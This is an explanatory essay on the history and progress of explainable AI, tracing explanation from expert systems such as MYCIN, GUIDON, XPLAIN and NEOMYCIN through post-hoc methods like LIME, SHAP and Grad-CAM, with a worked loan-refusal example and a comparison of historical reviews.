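# The Evolution of Explainable AI Research and Whether It Has Moved Forward or Backward

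## Explainable AI and the question of its progress

Explainable AI (XAI) is research on methods that make the outputs or workings of an AI system understandable to people. These methods range from printing the rules a program applied to reach a medical diagnosis to highlighting the part of a photograph that most affected an image classifier's label. Much of the same research goes under an older name, interpretability, which some authors reserve for models that people can understand directly and others use interchangeably with XAI. A history of the subject needs the broad sense of XAI, because researchers worked on explanation for decades before anyone used the term.

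Black boxes create most of the current demand for explanations. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes two kinds: functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and functions whose owners keep them secret. Publishing the code would open a secret function to inspection, but it would do little to explain a deep neural network, because people cannot follow how the network turns inputs into outputs even with full access to it. XAI research deals mostly with the first kind.

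### Who wants an explanation

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes a bank that uses a model to recommend whether to grant loans. A loan officer wants to check a single recommendation, and a list of similar past customers may be enough. A refused applicant wants to know the main reasons and what to change before applying again. An executive cares more about whether the model generally relies on sound factors than about any one customer. A regulator wants to know whether the whole system complies with the law, and the model's developers want to find the cases where it is unsure so that they can improve it. The officer and the applicant need a local explanation, which covers one output, while the executive and the regulator need a global one, which covers the model's overall behaviour.

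An explanation that suits one of these people can be useless to another. *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) gives the example of telling an applicant that the bank refused her because her credit score resembled another customer's, which might help an engineer but is of almost no value to her. The parties' interests can also conflict. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, consider a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have altered the outcome. Telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan gives her information she can use, but it also reveals the bank's threshold.

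*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that the same people took up the viewpoints of different roles at different times, including roles other than their own. A person's role is therefore only a rough guide to what they will ask.

Researchers have not served these audiences equally. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divides stakeholders into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and notes that users generally do not contribute to the research literature. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), researchers often built explanation algorithms with no specific use in mind, or mainly to help developers and other researchers inspect models. A survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), found that organisations often used explanations only internally, for troubleshooting.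 A method can therefore become much more useful to developers without helping the refused applicant.

### One refused loan, explained four ways

In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main consumer credit score in the United States, released data on applications for home-equity credit and challenged researchers to build explainable models of who would repay. The dataset has 23 features for each applicant. Suppose the bank turns down an applicant who has an external risk estimate of 60, on a scale where higher is safer, and has already used 80 per cent of her revolving credit.

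If the bank used an expert system, a program that reasons with knowledge written down by people, it could give her a rule trace, which lists the rules the program applied. The trace might show that one rule applied because her risk estimate was below 63, that another applied because her credit use was above 73 per cent, and that the two together led to refusal. The trace is accurate, but it doesn't include the reasons for setting the thresholds at 63 and 73.

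A justification would give the reason, for example that people who have used most of their available credit have little to fall back on when their income drops. Swartout drew this distinction in 1981 in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, based on work on a program that advised physicians on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. The program could report that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 when a patient's blood calcium was above 10, but not that it did so because high calcium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms that digitalis can also cause. The programmer needed that knowledge to write the rule, but the program worked without it. Swartout compared this to a cook who bakes a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for.

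Now suppose that the bank uses a black box trained on past loans. There are no written rules to trace, so the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, one that a separate method computes after training. The commonest kind is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. The applicant might learn that her risk estimate counted heavily against her, her credit use somewhat less, and that her long credit history counted slightly in her favour. Three attribution methods are especially well known:

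- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in that formula are the explanation.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who cooperated. It splits the gap between the model's average output and its output for this applicant, and credits each feature with its average effect over all the orders in which the features could come in.
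- Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on neural networks that process images. It measures how strongly the score for a label such as "cat" depends on the patterns in a late layer of the network, and draws the result as a coarse heat map over the picture.

Attributions can be valuable to the right person, such as a developer checking a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic, so a developer would know not to trust the accuracy figure.

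The bank could also replace the black box with an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to read directly. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) built one for the FICO data in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*. It uses tables of points. A risk estimate of 63 or less adds 1.799 points, one between 71 and 75 adds 0.269, and one of 81 or more subtracts 1.094. The model sorts the 23 features into ten groups, turns each group's points into a probability of default, and combines the ten probabilities. Our applicant can look up her 1.799 points and see how a better estimate would have changed them.

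Whether an interpretable model is less accurate depends on the data. Lundberg and Lee assumed that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin argues that the difference is often negligible for tables of meaningful features, such as loan data, but accepts that interpretability is much harder even to define for images. Chen and colleagues found no loss of accuracy compared with other common methods on the FICO data. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2021) report in *AI Explainability 360* that they entered a model with only two rules of three conditions each. It reached 72 per cent accuracy, compared with about 74 per cent for the best model of any kind.

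Like the rule trace, the points table still shows the applicant exactly what the model computed, but not why a low risk estimate should carry a penalty of 1.799 points. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why the system denied someone credit from asking why that person is not creditworthy. None of the methods that work on trained models answers the second question by itself, because the model learned correlations and nobody wrote down reasons.

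### A short timeline

In *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Schwalbe and Finzel trace the idea of a readable AI system to 1958, when John McCarthy proposed programs that would reason over statements in a formal language, which people could understand and correct. Expert systems followed in the 1970s and 1980s, and some, including the medical program MYCIN, had substantial explanation facilities. They lost popularity in the 1990s, largely because experts' knowledge is often implicit and hard to put into a program. Work on explanation continued more quietly. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik extracted readable decision trees from trained neural networks, and in 2004 van Lent and colleagues introduced the abbreviation XAI.

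Research on explainable AI surged after 2016. LIME, Grad-CAM and SHAP all appeared between February 2016 and May 2017. A research programme at the US defence agency DARPA popularised the name XAI, and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, gave companies a legal reason to care about explainability.

Large language models changed the problem again. A user can ask a model for its reasons and get a fluent answer, but that answer may not match what the model computed. Attribution scores are also less suited to a long generated text than to a single yes-or-no output. Many researchers have turned to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the components and computations inside a neural network that produce its behaviour.

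### Three senses of forward and backward

People who say that this history shows progress, or decline, can mean at least three different things.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computed. Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. She also argues that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misstate its reasons. She imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Because both correlate with race in the data, a separate explanation model could reproduce its predictions quite well with a rule about race, even though the original never used race. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that complete faithfulness is often impossible, and they aim for agreement in the neighbourhood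 of one case. The main disagreement is over whether local agreement is good enough. Chen and colleagues think it can fail a customer. For example, a bank may tell her that it refused her because she has too many open accounts, although the same model approved somebody else with the same number.

Another sense of progress is whether explanations help people understand, decide or act. FICO tested this in its challenge. Data scientists who knew the field saw the explanations without the model's predictions and had to guess those predictions. Accuracy counted for 70 per cent of the score and speed for 30. The two-rule model won. Its makers infer that people who have to work with a model may prefer one they can read directly. That is plausible, but FICO did not disclose the scores, and the testers were data scientists, not loan applicants.

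The last sense is continuity, meaning whether researchers build on earlier findings. In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) gave twenty practising auditors three kinds of explanation from a simulated expert system: a trace, a justification, and an account of the system's strategy. Justification changed the auditors' attitudes to the system the most. The experiment was small, and it measured acceptance, which is a weak form of usefulness because people can also accept bad advice. Still, later designers of explanations could have tested the result further or found reasons to set it aside, and whether they did either is part of the dispute over the field's direction.

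Explanations can become more faithful to a program but less useful to its users. Swartout described two ways for a medical program to explain itself. Programmers could write the explanations in advance in readable English, but these could become false if someone changed the code without updating them. Or the program could generate explanations from its own code and execution record, which guarantees that they match what the program does. When the digitalis program did this for a patient with a thyroid condition, it listed several steps of internal record-keeping that were more likely to confuse a physician than to help, and it only hinted at the important fact that it was about to reduce the dose.

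The same confusion can affect how people read modern results. Arya and colleagues' 2021 paper describes a company whose classifier sorted customer complaints. For complaints that the classifier had got wrong, experts there judged about 80 per cent of a newer method's explanations reasonable, against 40 per cent for an approach resembling LIME. The higher rating may not mean that the explanations were better, because an explanation seems reasonable when it fits what the expert expects, and the classifier may have computed something else.

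### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of study covers all three senses. Bibliometric studies statistically analyse publication counts, citations, keywords and authors. Systematic reviews select papers by stated rules and record the same facts about each. In user studies, researchers give people explanations and measure their understanding, trust or decisions.

| Evidence | Faithfulness | Usefulness | Continuity |
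|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on early systems | What a method could guarantee | Some trials with users | What later researchers had to build on |
| Historical reviews | Little | Little | Yes, as far as the reviewer's selection allows |
| Publication counts and citation maps | None | None | Whether newer papers cite older ones |
| Studies of disciplines, authors and funders | None | Indirectly, through whose problems received attention | Whether people and ideas crossed between fields |
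| Systematic reviews | How many papers tested it | How many papers ran user studies | Only where the reviewers recorded it |
| Tests against the model's computation | Yes | None | None |
| User studies | Little | Yes, for the people and task in the study | None |

Rudin points out that a huge number of papers on interpretable models, across many fields, do not have "interpretable" or "explainable" in the title, whereas recent papers do. Counting papers by searching for those words therefore misses much of the earlier work and makes the growth after 2016 look steeper than it was. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because a paper can cite Swartout in its introduction without using his work in its method. User studies come closest to the refused applicant's concerns, but the experiments of the 1990s and those of recent years used different systems, tasks and participants, so they can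 only be compared indirectly.

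## What the explanation systems of the 1970s to 1990s could do

Mueller and colleagues, in a 2019 review of the field's history, and William Clancey, in his later criticism of XAI, both argue that newer researchers should have learned from the expert systems of the 1970s to 1990s. The builders of those systems left detailed reports, so readers can check what the systems could do. Most come from two groups. A team at Stanford University, which included Clancey, built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. Swartout worked on the digitalis program at MIT and later continued his research on explanation at the University of Southern California.

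### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN's explanations started as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984), a chapter in the team's own account of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command, RULE, that displayed the LISP code of the rule the program was currently trying. The team then realised that an English version would be useful to doctors. In 1973 Gorry, who worked on medical programs at MIT, argued that experts could not use or improve such a program unless it explained its reasons in terms they understood, and the Stanford team made such explanations a research goal. Randall Davis replaced RULE with WHY and added a second command, HOW.

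MYCIN had about 450 if-then rules and worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could reach a conclusion about identity and checked the conditions of each. If it did not yet know whether a condition held, finding out became a new goal, with its own rules. When it had no rules for a goal, it asked the doctor. Most conclusions came with a certainty factor, a number up to 1 that indicated the strength of the evidence.

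*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) includes part of a MYCIN consultation in which the doctor, prompted to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, asks why this matters.

1. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays Rule 37, which it is using to find the organism's category. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a stain test), it is rod-shaped, and it is facultative, which means that it can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient also caught the infection outside hospital, the rule gives a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.
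2. The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN goes up one level and displays Rule 3, which needs the category in order to find the organism's identity. Rule 3 compares the organism with the members of its category and gives a certainty of 0.9 to those with the same need for oxygen.
3. The doctor types HOW 1.3, to ask how MYCIN reached the third condition of Rule 37. MYCIN goes down a level and reports that Rule 27 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic.
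4. The doctor types HOW 1.1, to ask about the stain test. The reply is "You said so", with the number of the question that the doctor had answered.

Each WHY question moved up the chain of goals towards the purpose of the consultation, and each HOW question moved down towards the doctor's own answers. The program could answer them because it kept a record called the history tree, which placed every goal under the rule that had made it necessary. The tree also showed whether each rule had succeeded and which condition had caused any failure.

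Because MYCIN recorded which rules had failed, it could explain why something had not happened. A doctor could ask why it had ruled out streptococcus. MYCIN searched for rules that could have concluded streptococcus, found only Rule 33, and reported that this rule required a spherical organism, while the patient's was a rod. When a doctor asked how it had used the finding about oxygen, it listed three rules that had used the finding, five that had failed because of it, and nine more that could have used it but had not succeeded. It could also report that it had skipped a rule because applying it would have led to circular reasoning.

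MYCIN processed typed English questions crudely, by matching them against about 50 patterns and a dictionary of about 1,400 words. This was often enough, because doctors use a fairly narrow vocabulary to discuss infections. But a doctor who wanted to know whether two organisms were the same had to ask about each and compare the answers.

MYCIN's rules used a library of 60 building blocks, each with a template for translating it into English. The English text of a rule therefore always matched the rule, and a new rule made from existing blocks needed no separate explanation. But Scott and colleagues did not try to generate explanations from the code that decided which rules to try and when. They wrote that knowledge by hand into separate question-answering routines, which could go out of date like any explanation written in advance.

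### Where the trace fell short

The gaps in these explanations became obvious when the Stanford group tried to teach with them. In the mid-1970s Clancey began work on GUIDON, a tutoring program for medical students. GUIDON gave a student a case that MYCIN had solved and compared the student's partial solutions with MYCIN's reasoning. From this comparison it estimated which parts of MYCIN's knowledge the student already had, and it used this estimate, called a student model, to decide how much to tell the student and when to test them. GUIDON had about 200 tutoring rules, according to *Intelligent Computer-Aided Instruction*, a chapter that draws on a report by Clancey and Bruce Buchanan. These rules were separate from the medical ones, so Clancey could also connect GUIDON to rules from other fields, including engineering, as he reports in *Transfer of Rule-Based Expertise Through a Tutorial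 Dialogue*.

MYCIN's medical knowledge turned out to be insufficient for teaching, although the group had assumed that only the teaching methods were missing. A doctor who already knows a rule may only need a reminder of it, but a student has to learn why it holds and when to use it. GUIDON could not explain either, and it could not advise a student on what to do next.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, illustrates the problem with a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under eight years old. The medical reasoning is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the child's teeth, which is an undesirable change to the body, so the doctor should not give it. MYCIN's rule contained only the age condition and the conclusion. The system would make the right decision for a six-year-old and display the right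 rule, but a student could not find out about the teeth by asking WHY or HOW, because the program contained no information about them.

The missing reason matters most when the rule gives bad advice. A doctor who knows that the rule is meant to prevent stained teeth can decide to accept the stains if the infection could kill the child and tetracycline would cure it. Clancey also describes a San Francisco Bay Area outbreak of a form of meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the organisms to the Bay Area. Someone who understood how the disease spread could make sense of these cases, but MYCIN's rules provided no way to do so.

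The rules also did not explain the order of MYCIN's questions. The program might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had entered Rule 535 before Rule 543. Elsewhere the order was deliberate, but the program had no record of the reason. For example, the rule on alcoholism first checks that the patient is over 17, because there is little point in asking whether a young child drinks. In a trace, this check looks like another piece of medical evidence.

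This could make an accurate trace baffling. In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a compromised host (someone with weakened defences against infection). Repeated WHYs showed that it would use the answer to determine whether the patient was immunosuppressed, and use that to determine whether the patient was taking steroids. A doctor would expect the opposite order, because steroids cause immunosuppression. The rules were probably ordered this way so that a doctor who answered "no" to the broad question could skip the narrower ones, but the trace did not include that reason.

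Swartout reached a similar conclusion from users' questions. In 1979 he asked medical students and fellows to run the digitalis program and ask questions aloud as they thought of them. He answered the questions himself and recorded the sessions. The program's existing explanations could answer questions about its method, such as how it calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body. But users also asked for reasons that the program could not give. One wanted to know why it recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. Another user didn't know how to answer when the program asked whether renal function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were working abnormally but not getting worse. The trials were informal and Swartout did not formally analyze them, so they cannot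 show how common each type of question was.

### Adding the missing reasons

It was not clear how much of the missing reasoning to add. An explanation of the tetracycline rule could go on to the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone, but few students would want that. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it connects to an idea they already know, and that this often means making the explanation more general. For example, one rule links a low white blood cell count to *E. coli* and two other bacteria. It makes sense once a student knows that a low count is a form of weakened immunity, and that people with weakened immunity tend to catch infections from bacteria already living in the body.

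Clancey describes a program that restated each of MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as part of a general story in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of the infection, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule on alcoholism, the program explained that drinking allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs, and also weakens the patient's defences.

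This was useful medical information, but MYCIN had not reasoned that way. Clancey did not think it should have, because doctors usually cannot confirm every step of the story, and experts tend to go straight from the evidence to the likely causes. He also noticed that when he asked physicians to justify rules they followed, they often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. A helpful justification may therefore describe reasoning that neither the program nor the expert carried out, and it can even be false. Teachers had long told medical students that bacteria eat glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited this explanation, but it still helped students remember the sign, so a test of their recall would not have shown that it was false.

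Swartout found a way to connect the justification to the program. In his system, XPLAIN, people wrote two bodies of knowledge instead of writing the advice program directly. The domain model contained facts, such as the effect that high blood calcium and digitalis both have on heart rhythm. The domain principles contained general methods, such as checking for conditions that add to a drug's dangers and reducing the dose when they are present. An automatic programmer then started from an abstract goal and applied the principles to the facts, step by step, until it had executable code. It recorded these steps in what Swartout called the refinement structure.

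If a doctor asked why the program was reducing the dose for a patient with high calcium, a text generator would find the current step in the record and trace it back to the facts and the principle that had produced it. The explanation therefore used the same facts from which the automatic programmer had derived the step. Clancey's restated meningitis rules lacked this connection because they were written after the original rules. With XPLAIN, correcting a fact and regenerating the program would change both the advice and its justification.

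Swartout (1983) reports that XPLAIN re-created major portions of the digitalis program and gave better explanations than before. This claim is about what the explanations contained, not what doctors learned from them. Swartout left aside several hard problems in automatic programming, such as choosing between ways to implement a step and recovering from dead ends. He and his colleagues later developed the approach into the Explainable Expert Systems framework. They thought that recording every reason behind a system's design was too large a task, so they concentrated on the reasons most important for explanations.

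Clancey's own solution was NEOMYCIN, which made the diagnostic strategy explicit. MYCIN already had a few meta-rules, which set the order in which to use other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one meta-rule put rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning another group of bacteria. This order follows from the principle that doctors should consider common causes first, since Enterobacteriaceae are a common cause of pelvic infections. But the meta-rule contained only the order for this one case, so a student could not learn the principle from it.

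NEOMYCIN kept the principle separate from the medical facts. One of its meta-rules, which came after the meta-rule for common causes, was to pursue any unusual causes. Labels in the medical knowledge showed which causes of a disease were unusual. When the program was considering bacterial meningitis, it looked up the causes with that label and investigated them in turn. The same meta-rule would work for any disease whose causes were labelled, and an explanation could refer to the general plan as well as to the particular bacteria. Diane Warner Hasling worked with Clancey on WHY and HOW explanations for the new system. According to Clancey (1986), NEOMYCIN also covered diseases that a doctor might confuse with meningitis, so that students could practise choosing between competing diagnoses. MYCIN's method of checking everything was good enough only because the system covered so few diseases.

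The separation required the Stanford group to spend many hours with the people who had written the rules, trying to establish what each condition was for. This was possible only because those people were still available.

### Follow-up questions and different users

MYCIN did not use earlier exchanges to interpret new questions, so a doctor could not ask a follow-up such as "and what about the other one?" When the Stanford group collected MYCIN's poor answers in 1979 and 1980, they found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, the data the program had about the patient and the earlier exchanges.

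Johanna Moore and Swartout worked on this problem in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (1989), using a program that advised people on improving their LISP code. The program planned each answer by starting with a goal, such as getting the user to understand a term, and choosing a way to achieve it, such as a definition. It kept a record of the plan, so if the user replied "Huh?", it could look up the goal that the answer had probably failed to achieve and try something else, such as an example. The user did not have to work out what was unclear and put it into words, which is often the hardest part for someone who is confused. The program could also use the record to decide what the user meant by "Why?" on its own.

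Other researchers tried to fit the first answer to the user. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype that rated its rules and concepts for complexity, and its concepts also for importance. It used these ratings and the user's level of expertise to choose which parts of a causal chain to show. GUIDON did something similar with its student model, but for teaching rather than giving advice. Few systems followed this approach. *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, from later in the 1980s, argued that individual user models were essential when users differed in knowledge or goals, and criticized most expert systems of the time for neglecting them.

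### Evidence from doctors and auditors

Most of the evidence so far consists of working programs and their builders' analysis of where the programs failed. That is good evidence about what a method can do, but weaker evidence about what users need. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked users directly. They collected questionnaires from 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a Stanford course on medical computing, and the other 61 were among 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors whom the researchers had selected at random. (The later chapter by the MYCIN team gives the total as 200, which does not match the paper.) The physicians rated 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, on a scale from −2 to +2. These were some of the average ratings:

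| A computer consultant should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

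Doctors rated explanation highest and perfect accuracy near the bottom. These ratings do not establish that they cared more about explanation than about accuracy, because the survey asked whether a program should *never* be wrong, which few people expect of a human consultant either, and it did not ask anyone to accept more errors in exchange for better explanations. The ratings also reflected what doctors thought they would want, and 46 per cent of them had no experience with computers. After the course, the participants who answered again demanded more overall, but the relative importance of the statements had not changed.

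All the respondents were connected to Stanford, through either the course or the medical school. Teach and Shortliffe warn that they cannot generalise with certainty to doctors across the country, yet later write that there is no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey. The warning seems better founded, especially as 59 per cent of the doctors outside the course did not reply. I would still be surprised if doctors elsewhere considered explanation unimportant, given how highly these respondents rated it. We can learn less from the survey about what kind of explanation doctors wanted, because the statement they rated covered both traces and justifications.

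Ye and Johnson compared three types of explanation in an experiment in the 1990s, when there was still little evidence that explanations affected users' confidence in an expert system. They based the three types on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of argument, in which a claim rests on data, a warrant connects the data to the claim, and backing supports the warrant. A trace mostly supplies the data and the steps, while a justification supplies the backing. They found that justification changed the auditors' attitudes the most, possibly because the auditors could already see the data but the backing was new to them.

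Ye and Johnson expected the result to carry over to other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Medicine and lending fit that description. But a persuasive explanation of a bad decision is also most dangerous in such fields, because the mistake is hard to discover.

*The Use and Effects of Knowledge-Based System Explanations* (1996) complained that since MYCIN people had assumed such systems needed explanations, and that no theory justified using them. Gregor and Benbasat (1999), in *Explanations from intelligent systems*, reviewed the existing experiments and offered a theory that combined Toulmin's model with research on learning and mental effort. They concluded that people will not use an explanation if getting it takes too much effort. They therefore recommended that designers show explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive,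 or put them behind a link, and fit them to the case at hand. They also expected explanations with adequate justification to increase trust and acceptance. Well before the surge of research after 2016, they already thought that the designers of newer intelligent systems were neglecting earlier lessons.

### Limits of the early systems

All of these explanations depended on knowledge that people had written down. XPLAIN needed facts and principles, NEOMYCIN needed labels and meta-rules, and GUIDON needed hundreds of teaching rules on top of the medical ones. Writing all this down was feasible for meningitis or a single heart drug, but none of the projects showed that it was feasible for medicine as a whole. More money would probably not have been enough, because some physicians could not justify their own rules.

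Traces, the simplest method of explanation, spread furthest. The Stanford group kept MYCIN's explanation features almost unchanged in EMYCIN, a version with the medical knowledge removed so that other people could add their own rules. By 1990 nearly all commercial tools for building expert systems offered traces in the style of MYCIN, while justifications, strategies and follow-up questions remained mostly in research prototypes. The features that people say the field later lost are therefore often ones that few users ever had. MYCIN itself never entered routine clinical use, so doctors did little testing of even its traces with real patients.

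Controlled tests were few and came late. Ye and Johnson published their test, which used a simulated system, 18 years after Scott and colleagues described the WHY and HOW commands.

### What the early work established

The following insights were available to researchers by 1999, though the evidence for them varies a great deal.

- A program can generate explanations from the rules it runs, so that the two always match. MYCIN demonstrated this for its rules, but not for the code that controlled them.
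- A program can explain why it did *not* reach a conclusion if it records its failures. MYCIN's answer about streptococcus is a working example.
- An accurate trace can leave out the reason for a decision. Clancey showed this by analysing MYCIN's rules, and users asked for such reasons in Swartout's informal trials.
- A justification can come from the same knowledge that produced the program, provided that someone records the derivation. XPLAIN did this for major portions of one medical program.
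- The reason for asking a question now is different from the reason a rule is true, and a program needs separate knowledge for each. GUIDON's failure to advise students on their next step exposed the gap, and NEOMYCIN showed one way to fill it.
- Explanation often takes more than one exchange. The Stanford group's collection of misunderstood questions supports this, and Moore and Swartout built a program that could respond to "Huh?".
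- Users with different knowledge need different explanations. GUIDON and the prototype by Wallis and Shortliffe showed that a program could adapt to them, but neither result measured how much users gained.
- Doctors regarded explanation as a very important feature of a computer consultant. This rests on Teach and Shortliffe's survey of 146 physicians with links to Stanford.
- Justification can make advice more acceptable than a trace does. The evidence is Ye and Johnson's experiment with auditors.
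- People ignore explanations that take too much effort to obtain. Gregor and Benbasat drew this conclusion from their review of earlier experiments.

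## How historical reviews divide the field into periods

In most histories of explainable AI, work on explanation flourished with expert systems, declined, and returned with deep learning. The histories differ on when this work began, how long the decline lasted, and what ended it.

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), written for DARPA's XAI programme, is the most detailed history. One of its co-authors, Clancey, helped build the early systems it describes. It sorts explanation systems into generations. First-generation programs mainly restated their own rules. By the mid-1980s researchers had realised that an accurate restatement often did not answer the user's question, and second-generation designers tried to allow for the user's knowledge, goals and situation. After an "Explainability Winter" of roughly two decades, a third generation emerged in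 the mid-2010s, partly because developers did not understand their own neural networks.

*Approaching Principles of XAI* (Ronge, Bauer and Rathgeber) largely follows this scheme but adds a period before expert systems. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, 2021) is organised by type of system: expert systems, machine learning, recommender systems, and neural-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with logical rules. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) also covers cognitive assistants, which help people carry out tasks, and the Semantic Web, standards for publishing data in a form that programs can interpret.

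Other histories are shorter. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) gives one before discussing the law and economics of explanation. Schwalbe and Finzel list milestones as background to their review of more than 50 surveys. Héder wrote a brief account for the magazine *ERCIM News*. Bollaert and Coppin (2024) divide XAI into waves in their French article *Vers l'XAI sémantique*.

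| History | Periods and dates | Turning points | Reasons for change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller and colleagues | First generation from the late 1970s; second from the mid-1980s; winter from the early 1990s to the early 2010s; third since the mid-2010s | Failure of restated rules to satisfy users; fall of expert systems; spread of deep learning | Scepticism about AI, then models that neither users nor developers understood |
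| Ronge and colleagues | Beginning, 1940s to early 1970s; expert systems, late 1970s to mid-1990s; winter, late 1990s to early 2010s; rebirth since then | Two slumps in AI research; comeback of neural networks | Each new kind of AI needed a new kind of explanation |
| Confalonieri and colleagues | Decline after the mid-1980s; recent revival | Successes of machine learning | Trust, legal rights and the need to find bias |
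| Chari and colleagues | Expert systems, cognitive assistants, Semantic Web, machine learning; no fixed dates | Move from rules to learned models | More data and computing power |
| Beaudouin and colleagues | Active from the 1970s; return in 2016 | Explainable Expert Systems in 1991; the GDPR in 2016 | Needs of deep learning researchers, the law and safety-critical industries |
| Schwalbe and Finzel | Milestones in 1958, the 1990s, 2004 and 2018 | McCarthy's proposal; decline of expert systems; the GDPR; DARPA's programme; a turn to users and evaluation | Difficulty of writing down expertise, then opaque models and legal pressure |
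| Héder | Systematic work from the 1980s; no formal periods | Human-computer interaction; machine learning; standards and the EU AI Act | Machine-generated models in place of structures designed by people |
| Bollaert and Coppin | Technical first wave; social-science second wave from about 2018; proposed semantic third wave | Arrival of non-expert users | Explanations made for engineers did not suit other people |

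### Where the story starts

Schwalbe and Finzel take their date of 1958 from *Logic meets Probability* (Belle, 2017), which reviews attempts to combine logical and statistical AI and stresses the need for a formal language to represent a system's knowledge. McCarthy's proposal is a natural precursor to that work. It concerned programs that people could understand and correct, rather than programs that answered questions about their own conclusions, so it is a better starting point for inherently interpretable models than for explanation in general.

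Ronge and colleagues start even earlier, with AI as a model of the brain. They quote Frank Rosenblatt, who described the perceptron, an early neural network he invented, as "first and foremost a brain model". But Rosenblatt was using AI to explain the brain, which is the reverse of explaining an AI system to people.

Héder emphasises human-computer interaction. He points to a 1986 book in which Winograd and Flores argued that a system should reflect the way its users think about their field. A system that does this may need less explanation. Most of the other histories start with expert systems. If the field began when programs first explained their conclusions to users, MYCIN is the strongest candidate for its starting point, because a doctor could ask it WHY and HOW.

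Schwalbe and Finzel, and Bollaert and Coppin, credit the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. The paper describes Full Spectrum Command, a computer game that trained US Army officers to command a light infantry company. One of the game's features was called "Explainable AI (XAI)."

The player commanded about 120 simulated soldiers. If the player ordered a platoon to clear a building, the program assigned one squad to secure the perimeter and the rest to the assault. It then divided the assault by floor and room until each soldier had a position to take. Soldiers also reacted to events on their own, for example by taking cover. A player watching one soldier might therefore not see how his behaviour followed from the order, and might blame the AI for a failure the order had caused.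 After the mission, the player could replay it, click on a soldier and choose questions from a menu. The program also marked important events on a timeline.

Van Lent and colleagues, who introduced the term XAI, name MYCIN and Explainable Expert Systems among their inspirations, so they were deliberately continuing the earlier work. Ronge and colleagues date the term to the 2010s, which is too late. They may have meant when the term became popular, which happened with DARPA's programme.

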